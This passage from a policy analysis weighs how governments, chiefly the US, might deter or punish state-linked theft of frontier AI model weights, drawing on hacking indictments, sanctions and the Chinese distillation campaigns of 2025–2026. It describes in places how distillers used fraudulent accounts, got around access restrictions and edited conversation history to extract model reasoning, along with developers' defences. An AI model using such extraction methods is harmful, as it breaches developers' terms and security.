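One aim of indictments is to disrupt hacking operations. An indictment can support the seizure of servers and web domains, and its technical detail helps other companies recognise the same hackers. Naming intelligence officers can also expose their colleagues. After the US, Britain and the Netherlands named several GRU officers in October 2018, investigators at the website Bellingcat used the names to find a vehicle register that listed 305 people who apparently worked for the GRU.

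Charges also let a government show its evidence, which matters when experts doubt an accusation, as some did after the Sony attack. They also give allies a specific accusation to support. In an early assessment of the late 2018 cases, Hinck and Maurer judged that Washington wanted to mobilise other countries more than it wanted to punish China. At the time, no American ally had brought comparable charges of its own, but some have since supported US charges in other ways. When the US charged seven China-linked hackers in March 2024, Britain imposed sanctions to match the American ones, according to NE Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure*.

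Most of these benefits help the next victim. An AI company whose weights have been stolen gains little from learning which tools the thief used. An allied condemnation may discourage a second theft, if it comes while the model still matters. But the charges against the GRU over the 2016 hacking of the Democratic Party took about two years, and one 2018 indictment described thefts that had ended in 2015. A stolen model would be obsolete well before the end of delays that long.

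Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* argued in 2020 that the United States should stop charging foreign state hackers and concentrate on disrupting them. But Hinck and Maurer pointed out that once charges have become routine, a foreign government may take their absence to mean that Washington tolerates the hacking. They also warned that other countries might charge American hackers in return, and China's 2025 wanted list of alleged NSA agents came close to that.

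### Who is hurt by an indictment

Charges tend to matter more to people who hack for money, because they want to travel, find customers and keep their names out of the newspapers. Boyusec disbanded within about a month of the charges against its employees. Karim Baratov, a criminal hacker whom Russian intelligence officers had used in the theft of Yahoo's user data, was living in Canada, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison. Hinck and Maurer suggested that cases like these might make contractors less willing to work for a state, or a state less willing to hire them.

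An indicted intelligence officer may never be able to holiday in Europe, but hacking is the officer's job, and the service will go on paying a salary and may even regard the charges as a distinction. Russia responded to international investigations by attacking the investigators. GRU officers hacked the World Anti-Doping Agency while it looked into Russian doping, and the chemical weapons watchdog while it examined the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Britain. Hinck and Maurer concluded that Russia was unlikely to take naming and shaming seriously.

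A small penalty can even backfire. Hinck and Maurer cite an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. It is unclear whether governments think this way about hacking, but intelligence officers who have seen dozens of colleagues charged, with few consequences, have a good idea of what to expect if they are charged too.

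This suggests that charges might deter a contractor who hoped to steal a model's weights and sell them. Charges would do much less to deter the elite services that RAND thought most capable of such a theft, because their officers are salaried and can stay in their own country.

The Justice Department's choice of cases also matters. It brought no case over the theft of the Office of Personnel Management's files, a theft Michael Hayden had called honourable. The FBI arrested Yu Pingan in 2017 for supplying a rare type of malware linked to that theft, but the charges did not mention the theft. Prosecutors later became more willing to bring charges over thefts of personal data that a foreign intelligence service might want. Maurer and Hinck (2019) describe charges over the theft of records on nearly 80 million customers of the health insurer Anthem, and the Equifax case followed. In both cases,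 though, the immediate victim was a company, as it would be if someone stole frontier weights.

### Punishing Russia for SolarWinds

In 2021 the United States punished an operation that looked like conventional spying. The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers then selected nine federal agencies and about 100 companies and broke into their networks. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, after finding the intruders in its own network.

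On 15 April 2021 the Biden administration publicly blamed the SVR. It expelled ten Russian diplomats, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new rouble bonds directly from the Russian state. The measures also answered Russian interference in the 2020 election and other grievances, so no one can say how much of the penalty was for the hacking. The White House justified its response by the scale of the intrusion and the cost to private companies of cleaning up after it, which allowed it to punish this operation without condemning espionage in general.

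Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return, and the SVR went on hacking. Microsoft reported in May 2021 that the same group had sent emails posing as messages from the US foreign aid agency to about 3,000 accounts. By October the group had attacked at least 140 technology resellers and service providers and broken into as many as 14. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the group had read the emails of some senior Microsoft executives.

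The sanctions may have had effects nobody can observe, such as deterring the SVR from another operation that reached 18,000 organisations. They clearly did not stop it from targeting American technology companies. The case does show that Washington sometimes punishes spying. But quietly copying one company's weights would leave far fewer victims facing costs, and a president would have to justify the response by the value of the stolen weights.

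### An engineer within reach

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, was living in the United States when prosecutors charged him in March 2024. His case shows what the courts can do when the defendant is in the country. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) lists what he took: information on Google's AI chips, how they communicate and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. He did not take model weights.

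Ding began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, promising in his application to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", as quoted in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026).

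In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict the former Google worker of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers had said he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The maximum sentence was 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

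On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the half of it that concerned economic espionage. He ruled that prosecutors had not shown, as the charge requires, that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The thefts that prosecutors described to the jury ended in the spring of 2023, but Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies came that November. According to Courthouse News, the judge said at an earlier hearing that it was "too great a leap" to infer from those dealings what Ding had intended months before.

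The government might have avoided the problem by treating the December download as the theft. At a later hearing, described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, Judge Chhabria doubted that prosecutors had put this argument to the jury. Ding's lawyer said a few sentences would have been enough to make it. In the ruling, the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

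The seven theft convictions stood. The defence asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reports $25,000. The Justice Department has appealed over the espionage counts, and Ding has appealed his conviction.

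On 19 October, seven weeks after he was sentenced, the State Department sanctioned businesses connected to him under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The sanctions covered Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus (which had provided Zhisuan's first funding) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The United States had first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

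The State Department can impose sanctions of this kind without a jury. It had to find only that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets, and did not have to connect the company to the Chinese government. The penalty was moderate. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The ban could hurt an investor such as MiraclePlus if it hoped to raise American money, but Zhisuan was a small company with little to lose.

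China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The ministry also said China's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

An employee thinking of copying weights might still find the case frightening, since Ding lost his career and his liberty. A state that recruited such an employee would have less reason to fear it, because Ding's sentence was light compared with the maximum and the only attempt to tie the theft to a government failed, at least until the appeal. A professional intelligence service would leave less evidence of its involvement than Ding left in his job applications. It would also have good reason to get its recruit out of the country before anyone noticed the theft.

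### What the record implies for *r* and *L*

FireEye's figures allow a rough estimate of *r*, the chance that a government responds once investigators have noticed an operation and traced it. FireEye had noticed and traced 72 groups with reasonable confidence. By mid-2019 the United States had brought seven cases against Chinese hackers. If each case concerned a different one of these groups, about one group in ten faced charges. Setting *r* to 0.1 in the worked example lowers the chance of a penalty from 0.12 to 0.048 and raises the penalty needed to deter the theft from 208 to about 521, more than five times what the model is worth.

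The true figure for frontier weights is probably higher than 0.1. Many of the 72 groups must have taken things no president would hear about, and the SolarWinds sanctions suggest that Washington is more likely to act in exceptional cases. But Chinese officials making their own estimate will also consider the penalties Washington has withheld since 2024.

*L*, the harm the response does, has varied far more than *r*. Suppose that an indictment does a state 10 units of harm through exposed hacking tools, nervous contractors and embarrassment. Even if charges were certain to follow whenever investigators traced a theft, the expected penalty would be 4.8, against an expected gain of 25, so charges alone could not deter the theft. The sanctions that Obama threatened in 2015 would have done China much more harm because they targeted companies with business to lose. This threat is also the only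 measure in this record that was followed within weeks by a promise from a head of state, who made it while he could still avoid the penalty.

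## How Washington has responded to Chinese hacking and AI distillation since 2024

Chinese officials trying to predict Washington's reaction to a theft of weights have newer evidence than Obama's 2015 threat. Since 2024 the US government has blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for breaking into American telephone networks, and Chinese AI companies for distilling American models on a huge scale. It sanctioned one contractor over the telephone break-ins but shelved a plan to sanction the ministry behind it. It does not appear to have penalised anyone for distillation.

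### Salt Typhoon and the shelved sanctions

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese hackers who spent years inside the networks of telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the hackers had also copied information about surveillance ordered by American courts, which Beijing could have used to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* mentions reports that the hackers got into the phones of Trump and Vance.

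In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, which it accused of taking part in the break-ins and having ties to the Ministry of State Security. That August, agencies from the United States and twelve other countries named the same company and two more as suppliers to China's army and intelligence services. China has denied involvement.

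In early December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Trump administration had halted a plan to go further and sanction the ministry itself, to avoid derailing a trade truce with China. The paper also reported that the administration would not introduce major new export controls. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard. The Treasury declined to comment when Axios asked about it. An American official said the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security".

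The sanctions would probably have done the ministry little direct harm, since a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to keep money in American banks. But they would have placed the blame on the Chinese state and made banks and suppliers warier of dealing with the ministry. Washington had been less hesitant with Russia. Obama sanctioned two Russian intelligence services in December 2016, and Biden punished Russia over SolarWinds. Russia had much less economic leverage over the United States, which fits the reported reason for sparing China, but the difference may also be due to different presidents making these decisions.

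Axios wrote that the Trump administration had yet to mount any public response to Salt Typhoon. That overlooks the August statement, but it seems right that the administration had announced no penalties. In November 2025, the administration's telecommunications regulator had also voted to roll back security rules for American carriers that the break-ins had prompted.

Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down their criticism of China during trade talks. He said indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations all remained possible. American officials showed that they would still act against Chinese contractors when they seized QTFY's domains in August 2026, but they have been more reluctant to punish the ministry that hires such contractors.

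### Approved for the Entity List but not added

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025. The administration had held off adding them to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

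The committee approved action against DeepSeek before American developers published their main evidence of distillation in February 2026, and it had flagged the companies for various national security risks. The delay therefore does not show that Washington withheld a penalty for distillation. It is still evidence about *r*, the chance of a response, because officials had already gathered their evidence and reached a decision, and only the political will to act on it was missing.

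A listing could have hurt DeepSeek considerably. In January 2026 the administration began to review sales of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese commercial buyers case by case instead of with a presumption of refusal. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommended listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with a presumption of refusal, which would have denied all three case-by-case review.

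Listed companies can also evade the restrictions through new, unlisted subsidiaries, which some Chinese technology companies have set up within weeks of being listed. The Commerce Department wrote a rule to extend the restrictions automatically to any business at least half owned by a listed company, but it suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of the truce.

### From company disclosures to a government warning

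Distillation is the closest precedent involving frontier AI, and American companies warned about it before their government did. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect its models' answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Google described similar attempts on Gemini. Just Security recounts that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

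CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. One of the datasets that DeepSeek used to refine its R1 model contained about 6.4 billion. If the three companies shared the tokens equally, each would have had about 8 to 21 times as many as that dataset, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS describes. That is still a great deal of training material, and the estimate covers only the campaigns that Anthropic detected.

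The government's response began on April 22nd, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill AI models. He promised to share information with American companies and to "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. On the 24th the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

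On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely "with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

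That wording is much weaker than an accusation that Beijing ordered the campaigns. In American intelligence reports, "likely" conventionally means a probability of about 55% to 80%. Awareness also falls far short of the instruction or control that would make China legally responsible for a private company's acts.

Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek may have used the newer models to train later versions of its own, but the discrepancy gives Beijing an easy way to question the rest of the case.

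The agencies recommended only defensive steps. They advised American companies to watch for unusual accounts, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copying less useful.

The House bill would go further. Officials would have 180 days to identify the companies behind such campaigns, and would publish their names. A government committee would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American property. Just Security defends leaving the freeze to the president's discretion, because a president who can postpone a penalty can bargain with it. In April the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

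A stricter bill might not have produced quicker penalties. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires the government to sanction foreigners who take part in significant thefts of trade secrets, but the United States first used it three years after it became law. Even when a penalty is mandatory, the executive branch has to decide that a particular theft qualifies.

### Measures with other stated grounds

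Washington imposed restrictions on Chinese AI companies in 2026, some of them severe. Officials gave reasons other than distillation for the DeepSeek ban, but a reader could easily take it for a punishment because *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes it alongside the distillation accusations.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| June | Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and others to a list of Chinese military companies | Links to the Chinese military |
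| 24 July, published 20 October | Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek products | Data security |
| 19 October | Sanctions on five businesses linked to Linwei Ding | Theft of Google's trade secrets |
| 16 November | New licences for AI chips in overseas data centres | Chinese companies' use of American chips to train advanced models |

The Department of Homeland Security, which issued the DeepSeek order, objected that the company's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems. It also warned that federal employees' prompts could become useful intelligence. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order does not cite the distillation advisory. The advisory came out more than six weeks after the order's date.

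The order probably did DeepSeek little harm. Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use its products, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), and a Chinese company probably did not rely on sales to the US government. The order also remained unpublished for almost three months, so it could not have deterred other companies during that time.

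The October sanctions over Ding's thefts went beyond the investment ban for some targets. According to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, the government also froze the American property of three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus and prohibited almost all transactions with them. Washington can therefore impose a serious financial penalty for stealing AI secrets during the truce. But it chose to sanction start-up investors rather than a leading Chinese developer or a government ministry.

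The chip rule hurt Chinese developers more. Companies had been avoiding export controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an increased risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chip exporters and data centres must also check who owns and controls their customers.

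The rule took effect on 19 November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from about six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. But the restriction applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil American models, so it gives Moonshot no reason to stop distilling.

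### Whether distillation fell

Nobody has published a count of distillation over time like FireEye's count of break-ins. The September advisory suggests that the campaigns continued after the companies exposed them. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

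Anthropic reported further industrial-scale distillation attempts in October and introduced new defences, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). One defence, "preserved thinking", prevents customers from editing a conversation's history, a technique distillers could use to draw out a model's reasoning. Zhou also confirmed that, as of mid-October, the United States had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation.

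Some evidence suggests that such defences work. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on a smaller existing model. This anonymous account suggests that denial helped delay one model, but it doesn't show how much distillation fell across the industry. By the time of the delay, Washington had been accusing Chinese companies of distillation for seven months without penalising any of them for it.

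Z.AI's history is another reason to doubt that the Entity List would have stopped distillation. The Commerce Department listed the company, then known as Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the American agencies accused it of large-scale distillation the following year. This is only a partial test, because Z.AI had no reason to think that it could get off the list by leaving American models alone. The listing might have worked better if the department had offered to remove the company in return for not distilling them.

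### Why China is expensive to punish

China dominates the refining of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other products. In October 2025 China announced a broad licensing system for rare earth exports, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. On 30 October he and Xi agreed in South Korea that Washington would not impose the tariff and that China would postpone the licensing system.

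Either government can now hurt the other by breaking the agreement. If Washington sanctioned the Ministry of State Security, Beijing could bring back the licensing system and leave American factories short of magnets. CSIS found that the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little protection against a long restriction. Just Security expected Beijing to retaliate this way over distillation as well, because American AI companies sell too little in China to be good targets.

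Retaliation for a penalty therefore falls on companies other than the one that suffered the theft. An AI company that lost its weights would want a strong response, while carmakers and defence manufacturers would want the magnets to keep coming, and a president has to weigh the two. Suppose sanctions are worth 10 units to Washington, and it sees a 30% chance of retaliation that would do 50 units of harm. The expected harm is 15 units, more than the sanctions are worth, so Washington leaves the theft unpunished even if it has no doubt about who was responsible.

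Beijing can make the same calculation. If it concludes that *r* is 0.05 instead of 0.25, the chance of a penalty in the worked example falls from 0.12 to 0.024. The penalty needed to deter the theft then rises from 208 to about 1,042, more than ten times what the model is worth.

The chip rule shows that this restraint does not always hold. The Commerce Department announced the rule as Trump headed for Asia, less than a year after the *Financial Times* reported that there would be no major new controls. The administration was evidently willing to risk angering China to protect the American lead in computing power. It might take the same risk over stolen weights, because they threaten that lead more directly than stolen phone records do.

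### What the truce gives Beijing to lose

Trade can also strengthen the American position. Under the truce, China avoids the 100% tariff, and more than 100 of its companies have stayed off the Entity List. Washington could withdraw these benefits after a theft, so *L*, the harm a response could do, is larger than it would be if the United States had already imposed every penalty. Obama's unused sanctions gave him this kind of leverage in 2015.

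Beijing seems to value the arrangement. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told Global Times that holding off on the Entity List, if true, was "a positive signal". In October 2026, China's commerce ministry objected to the DeepSeek order and the trade-secret sanctions, but also urged Washington to honour the two presidents' "important consensus" and make good use of their new dialogue on AI (China Economic Net, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

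In its other public replies, China questions American motives. The foreign ministry has repeatedly accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security, and the commerce ministry attributes China's AI progress to research and investment. Hu argued that export controls have had little effect except to make Chinese companies more self-reliant. If Chinese leaders believe this, they will fear new controls less. But Moonshot's forecast suggests that controls can hurt a developer badly for at least a year, which is a long time in AI.

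Whether the truce deters or protects a thief depends on how much it changes the likelihood of a response (*r*) and the harm a response would do (*L*). If the truce makes a response only a fifth as likely, that harm must be more than five times as great for the overall threat to be stronger. Losing the truce might well do China that much harm, but the prospect would deter a theft only if Chinese leaders thought the theft would end the truce.

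They have had little public reason to think so. In 2015 American officials said what they wanted China to stop and what would happen if it did not. In 2025 the administration reportedly held back its sanctions to protect trade, and it announced no demand in return. The Salt Typhoon break-ins began well before the truce, so Washington may have been overlooking an old offence without meaning to excuse new ones. But the American agencies that exposed QTFY said it was still hacking in June 2026, and the truce survived that too. Washington may have given Beijing a clearer warning in private.

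### How far the cases carry over to weights

Distillers break a developer's terms of use, but they are paying customers and may not be breaking American law. According to an article in Just Security, charges of unauthorised access might succeed, but it is less certain that a model's answers count as trade secrets. Prosecutors would have a much easier case against a hacker who copied weights, because the hacker would have broken into a private network, which is plainly a crime, and taken a file that its owner had tried to keep secret.

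Accusations of distillation also expose American companies to a charge of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on text and images taken from the internet, often without permission. That charge would not excuse a theft of weights, so Beijing would have to argue instead that everyone spies, an argument Trump has already made.

Developers can also limit distillation with their own defences, and each new model gives them another chance to do so, so Washington could reasonably leave much of the work to them. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have no such options, and the government would be under more pressure to respond. Its failure to punish distillation is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat stolen weights than the similarity between the two suggests.

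A theft of weights would be closer to Salt Typhoon in method. A state service or its contractors would probably carry it out, quietly and for intelligence purposes. Commerce Department listings target companies that buy technology, so they would have little effect on such a service unless it passed the model to a Chinese developer. To punish the theft directly, Washington would have to act against the Ministry of State Security or the army. It reportedly decided against sanctioning the ministry over Salt Typhoon in 2025, although the hackers had reached the communications of senior American politicians.

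The 2026 measures may also have raised the expected gain from stealing weights by making the legal and semi-legal alternatives harder. A Chinese developer that can no longer distil well, or rent enough chips to train a large model, would gain more from a stolen one, as Anthropic's warning about displaced theft implies. The chip rule would limit how widely the developer could run the stolen model, but it would hinder an intelligence service much less. The measures attach no penalty to theft, so the expected penalty may be unchanged.

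## Whether stealing a frontier model would be treated as an escalatory act

A government that discovered a theft might go beyond sanctions and respond with sabotage or military force. Even a small chance of that could deter a thief. In the worked example, the victim has a 0.48 chance of detecting and tracing the theft, and the thief expects to gain 25. If a military confrontation would do the thief 10,000 units of harm, a hundred times the model's value, and a traced theft had a 1% chance of leading to one, the expected harm would be 48 and the theft would not be worthwhile. Based on history, though, a thief has little reason to think the chance is as high as 1%.

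### What followed the theft of weapons secrets

Klaus Fuchs was a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

The governments that lost the secret put people on trial. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. In 1953, the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had helped pass on information from Los Alamos. American codebreakers identified another physicist there, Theodore Hall, from intercepted Soviet telegrams, but prosecutors never charged him. Using the telegrams in court would have revealed that the United States could read them.

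No government responded with force. By the time Fuchs confessed, the Soviet Union had its own bomb, which made force more dangerous. But Western governments had known about some of the spying since September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given the Soviets secrets and samples of uranium. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949. Even so, the response was a ten-year prison sentence for Nunn May and tighter secrecy. In 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, America's wartime partner in building the bomb.

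The prospect of a rival with the bomb caused much more alarm than the theft did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both ideas concerned what a rival could do with the weapon, regardless of how it had learned to build one. The victim of a weight theft might likewise react mildly to the copying and much more strongly to what the thief did with the model.

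Later thefts of weapons technology followed the same pattern. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them in its nuclear programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of a faulty summons. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing design information on several American warheads. Congress responded by creating a new agency to run the weapons laboratories.

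Some responses to technology theft have been covert. In the early 1980s a KGB officer gave French intelligence thousands of documents on Soviet theft of Western technology. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. Gus Weiss, who had worked on the case at the White House, later wrote that the CIA had also planted flawed designs for Soviet spies to collect. An AI developer could similarly plant a sabotaged decoy model, and the thief could not easily protest without admitting the theft.

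### Surveys and wargames

Researchers have tested how people respond to cyberattacks, but mostly to attacks that cause damage, so the results probably overstate how people would react to a copied file.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing in Good Authority, describe an experiment with almost 1,100 Americans recruited online. Each participant read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure, with varying levels of harm. When the attack killed thousands of people, 62% supported retaliatory airstrikes after a nuclear attack and 55% after a conventional one, but only 42% after a cyberattack. Since most people did not support airstrikes even after a cyberattack that deadly, they are unlikely to support them after a theft that killed nobody.

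In a survey described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), support for retaliation also fell as the government became less certain who was responsible. The survey asked 2,025 people to choose between responses to hypothetical attacks. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible, or 40% certain that it was Britain. A thief who plants a false trail may therefore weaken the response even if investigators still think they know who did it.

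Survey respondents have little time to think and no advisers, so wargames may be a better guide to how governments behave. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran one with 580 players, many with government, military or industry experience, divided into 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong rival. The organisers told some teams that they had a cyber weapon that would probably cut the rival off from its nuclear forces, others that the rival had such a weapon against them, and the rest both or neither.

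In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and seized it, and no team used nuclear weapons. In the second, the rival invaded and prepared its own nuclear forces, and 9% of teams used nuclear weapons. Every team that did so had the cyber weapon. Among teams with the cyber weapon, 21% of those that were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that were. If the organisers divided the teams evenly, 21% was only about six teams.

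Fear of the rival's cyber weapon did not lead any team to strike first. Many players said it made them more cautious, because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. But some teams took dangerous precautions, such as letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or automating the decision to launch.

A government that learned its rival had stolen a model skilled at hacking would be in much the same position as the vulnerable teams. The game suggests that it would hold back from attacking but might loosen control over its own weapons. The thief would be more like the teams with the cyber weapon, which were the most aggressive. If the comparison holds, a thief who trusted the stolen model too much might be more dangerous than an angry victim.

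### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) follows earlier work on conflict in defining escalation as what happens when at least one side thinks the other has crossed an important threshold. By this definition, a theft is escalatory if the victim thinks it crosses such a threshold.

Erica Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and Shawn Lonergan gave four reasons why governments seldom escalate after a cyber operation:

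- The victim may have no cyber weapon ready, because breaking into a valuable target can take months of preparation.
- Even if it has one, the effects are uncertain and often small.
- Using it involves trade-offs, since an attack can expose access that the victim would rather keep for spying.
- Cyber operations usually do too little damage to justify a military response.

The record up to 2019 supports Borghard and Lonergan. They cite a survey of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, in which victims mostly responded at a low level and with similar severity to the original incident. They knew of only two cases in which a state had used force in response to hacking: American drone strikes on the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither target was a state that could retaliate forcefully. In *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (2022), Erica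 Lonergan added that cyberattacks had played a negligible role in the early weeks of Russia's war in Ukraine.

The first three reasons apply to the theft of weights about as well as to any other intrusion. The fourth is weaker because it depends on the victim having lost little, and a government that thought a model would determine its future might not see the loss as small.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) instead points to a long-term rise in the severity of cyberattacks. Since Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, states have wrecked companies' networks, disrupted British hospitals and cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter. None of these attacks started a war, but each made the next one seem less exceptional. Theft could likewise lead to more severe attacks if a state that got away with copying weights went on to alter them.

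The evidence also comes mainly from peacetime. An Atlantic Council article argues that this evidence does not show that cyber operations remain safe once two countries' armed forces are confronting each other. The Institute for Defense Analyses similarly criticized the claim that cyber operations can calm a crisis, calling it an extrapolation from studies that were not designed to test it. A theft that caused a diplomatic row in a quiet year might therefore be much more dangerous during a standoff over Taiwan.

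### Why weights might be different

The strongest reason to expect a harsher response is that a state with enough chips could have a stolen model running within days. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn Fuchs's information into a bomb, because it had to produce plutonium and build the weapon.

The victim might also believe that its lead was about to become permanent. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of developing their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made AI development only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A government that expected to start this process a few months before its rival might see that head start as decisive, and a single theft could erase it.

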